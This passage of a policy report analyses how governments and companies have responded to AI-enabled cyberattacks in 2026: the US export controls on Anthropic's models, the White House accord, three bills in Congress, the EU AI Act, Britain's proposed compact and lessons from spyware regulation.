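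According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to three conditions set by Lutnick: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

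The promised reports could help against attackers who use Anthropic's models, including those who get access through criminal resellers or stolen keys. But in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that every American developer now has a reason to block too much, since a model that blocks too little could be the next to face export controls. Defenders would then have to work around the filters while attackers used foreign or open-weight models.

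### Why export controls fit hosted models badly

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. But a hosted model can stay on American servers while people abroad use it, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The US government appears to have relied partly on the idea of a "deemed export", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it.

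The order's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department often tells companies by private letter that they need a license, usually to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the department can restrict a whole model because of outputs that don't exist yet. Jeffrey Kessler, a department official, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

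Even with a firm legal basis, the tool would miss most attackers:

- A foreign attacker with an ordinary account could lie about nationality. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so many of these attackers would have had to hide their location anyway.
- An attacker who uses a criminal reseller or a stolen key appears under someone else's name, and that person may be American.
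- Open-weight models have so far escaped these license requirements, as Reddie notes, because nobody can contain them after release.

The order most reliably affects foreigners who tell the truth about themselves, most of whom are not attackers. It did work as an emergency switch. Nobody could use either model within five hours of the letter, although an attacker could still use GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model instead.

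Earlier controls on security technology had similar side effects. The United States is one of dozens of countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years getting exemptions for defenders. In the 1990s, American controls on strong encryption led companies to ship products with weaker encryption, which attackers exploited.

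The threat of another order may matter more than the first order did. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies wouldn't dare to defy the White House. Ten days before the controls, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before trusted partners got it. The review is officially voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary it can be after what happened to Anthropic. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that OpenAI did not consider this the best process.

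Informal pressure can delay a dangerous model much sooner than a new law could. But it leaves companies guessing what standard they have to meet, and it lets officials treat a company they dislike more harshly. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that controls on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised questions about its motives.

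### What the shutdown meant for allies

Defenders in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no claim under their contracts, because the law had forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. Buying through a different cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to Anthropic itself, so every platform lost the models at once. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

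The shutdown's practical harm was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, other models remained available, and most break-ins still depend on basic security failures. If attackers usually need six months to get a comparable model, a 19-day shutdown uses up about a tenth of defenders' head start. A similar order during a major attack could do much more damage, especially to an organization that relied on the model to contain intruders automatically.

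Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS service in a crisis, and that possibility led European allies to build their own system, Galileo. Most countries can't afford to do the same with frontier AI. The paper suggests that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and run open-weight models on computers they control, which it estimates would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

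Such models would usually be weaker than the best hosted models, so allies would still want access to the hosted ones. The United States could help its allies without giving up much by promising that any future order would let approved foreign defenders keep their access. Anthropic and other companies would have to verify those defenders in advance, and their trusted access programs already do much of this.

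### What American companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) adds that the accord has four layers of controls and audits, which Congress might later turn into law. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

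Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves". An accord without penalties depends on the companies' goodwill and the threat of stricter rules. But good auditors could check claims that outsiders currently have to trust, such as how quickly a company bans attackers and how often its classifiers miss an attack. That would help against misuse of American hosted models, but not against misuse of DeepSeek's models, which most of the known ARTEX attackers used.

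Breaking into a computer is already a crime, whether or not an AI agent does it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight and the attack contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the campaigns of autumn 2026 would probably fall outside this definition because people were directing the agents.

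### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills address dangerous models in general and have no special rules for hacking, so their effect on it would depend mostly on who tests the models and when.

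| Proposal | Who would test models | What it could do about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Expose weak safeguards, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Keep a model off the market until it has approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Test models before the developer's own staff use them, and make developers liable for some attacks |

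The FRONTIER Act would probably affect attackers the least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original July version required audits, risk plans and incident reports, with stricter rules for larger developers. Reports of misuse could still help other companies look for the same attacker.

Approval under the MONITOR Act would work better against novices and ordinary criminals, who depend on products that anyone can buy. A regulator could require that a model's filters work before the model goes on sale. The act would not help when a developer's unreleased model causes the harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

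The SAFE AI draft covers that case, because it would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it is less clear whether it covers a criminal's use of a model, since the user intended the attack even though the developer didn't. If courts held developers responsible in such cases, companies would have a strong reason to find attackers quickly, but also a reason to refuse more legitimate penetration testers.

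Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If the gap that the AI Security Institute measured holds, attackers would by then have been able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra for 13 to 16 months. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but those powers couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

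All three proposals could apply to American open-weight models before release. They would affect Chinese developers much less, because a developer that sells nothing in the United States has little reason to comply. They would barely affect an intelligence service running an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested slowing development, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking training and deployment until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal center for AI standards would decide when a pause was justified.

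David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making competition too expensive for newcomers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a similar concern about government review in general, that it could let only a few models through. Andrew Ng, who founded the article's publisher, discloses that he sits on Amazon's board.

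The charge has some basis, because Anthropic could afford permanent evaluators and long reviews more easily than a new company could. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. But an outline that lets the government block Anthropic's own training runs would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. Requirements that apply only above a certain level of hacking ability, and public money to pay for small developers' tests, would answer much of the criticism.

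A pause could also reduce defenders' head start. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If that delayed American models by two or three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap of four to seven months would shrink to between one and five. The gap would shrink less if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models to train their own, because they would slow down too. Defenders could also use the time to install patches. A pause would not affect criminals running ARTEX on existing models.

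### Europe's rules and Britain's proposal

The EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

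A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists cyber offense as one of four risks they must always assess, including whether a model lets less skilled people carry out serious attacks. Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role, though such a report, like a late ban, would mainly help later targets.

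The act's exemption for free and open-source models doesn't cover the systemic-risk duties. On paper, the EU can regulate a powerful Chinese open-weight model that its developer offers in Europe, which makes the act broader than the White House Accord, but enforcing it against a company with no European business would be difficult. The act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover European governments' hacking agents.

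Britain has proposed an international agreement instead of starting with a domestic law. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and it mainly aims to keep humans in control of AI, not to stop people from misusing it.

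A G20 agreement that developers test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights could affect the supply of models to every kind of attacker, because China and the United States are both members. No American or European rule can do that alone. The agreement wouldn't bind North Korea, which isn't a member. The G20's membership could also cause the agreement to fail, since several of the governments that would have to agree use hackers against one another.

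### What the spyware market can teach

Governments have some experience regulating the sale of cyberattacks. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware and hacking for hire. In April 2025, more than 20 governments supported a voluntary code of practice for states. Its four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

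The process accepts that governments will keep buying hacking tools for police work and intelligence. It calls on them to control their own use, choose suppliers carefully and act against irresponsible sellers. This is a realistic way to handle the conflict between their roles, because few of the governments that are important customers would have joined a total ban. The United States could apply the same principles to the companies that will hack for it under the August memorandum, by refusing contracts to any company that sells the same agents to abusive regimes or keeps poor records of what the agents did.

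The approach should work best against registered companies such as NSO Group, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2021 to limit its access to American technology. But Israel, NSO's home country, did not support the Pall Mall code, so the approach still only partly covers the market, even though the market is made up largely of registered companies.

Criminal AI services are harder to regulate because their sellers can disappear and reopen under another name, but the four that ThreatDown examined all depended on legitimate suppliers. Governments that support the Pall Mall code could extend it to these suppliers, asking them to identify resellers and cut off those that serve criminals. This would raise costs for novices and small gangs who rent access, but it would do much less against a group that downloads both parts of its agent for free.
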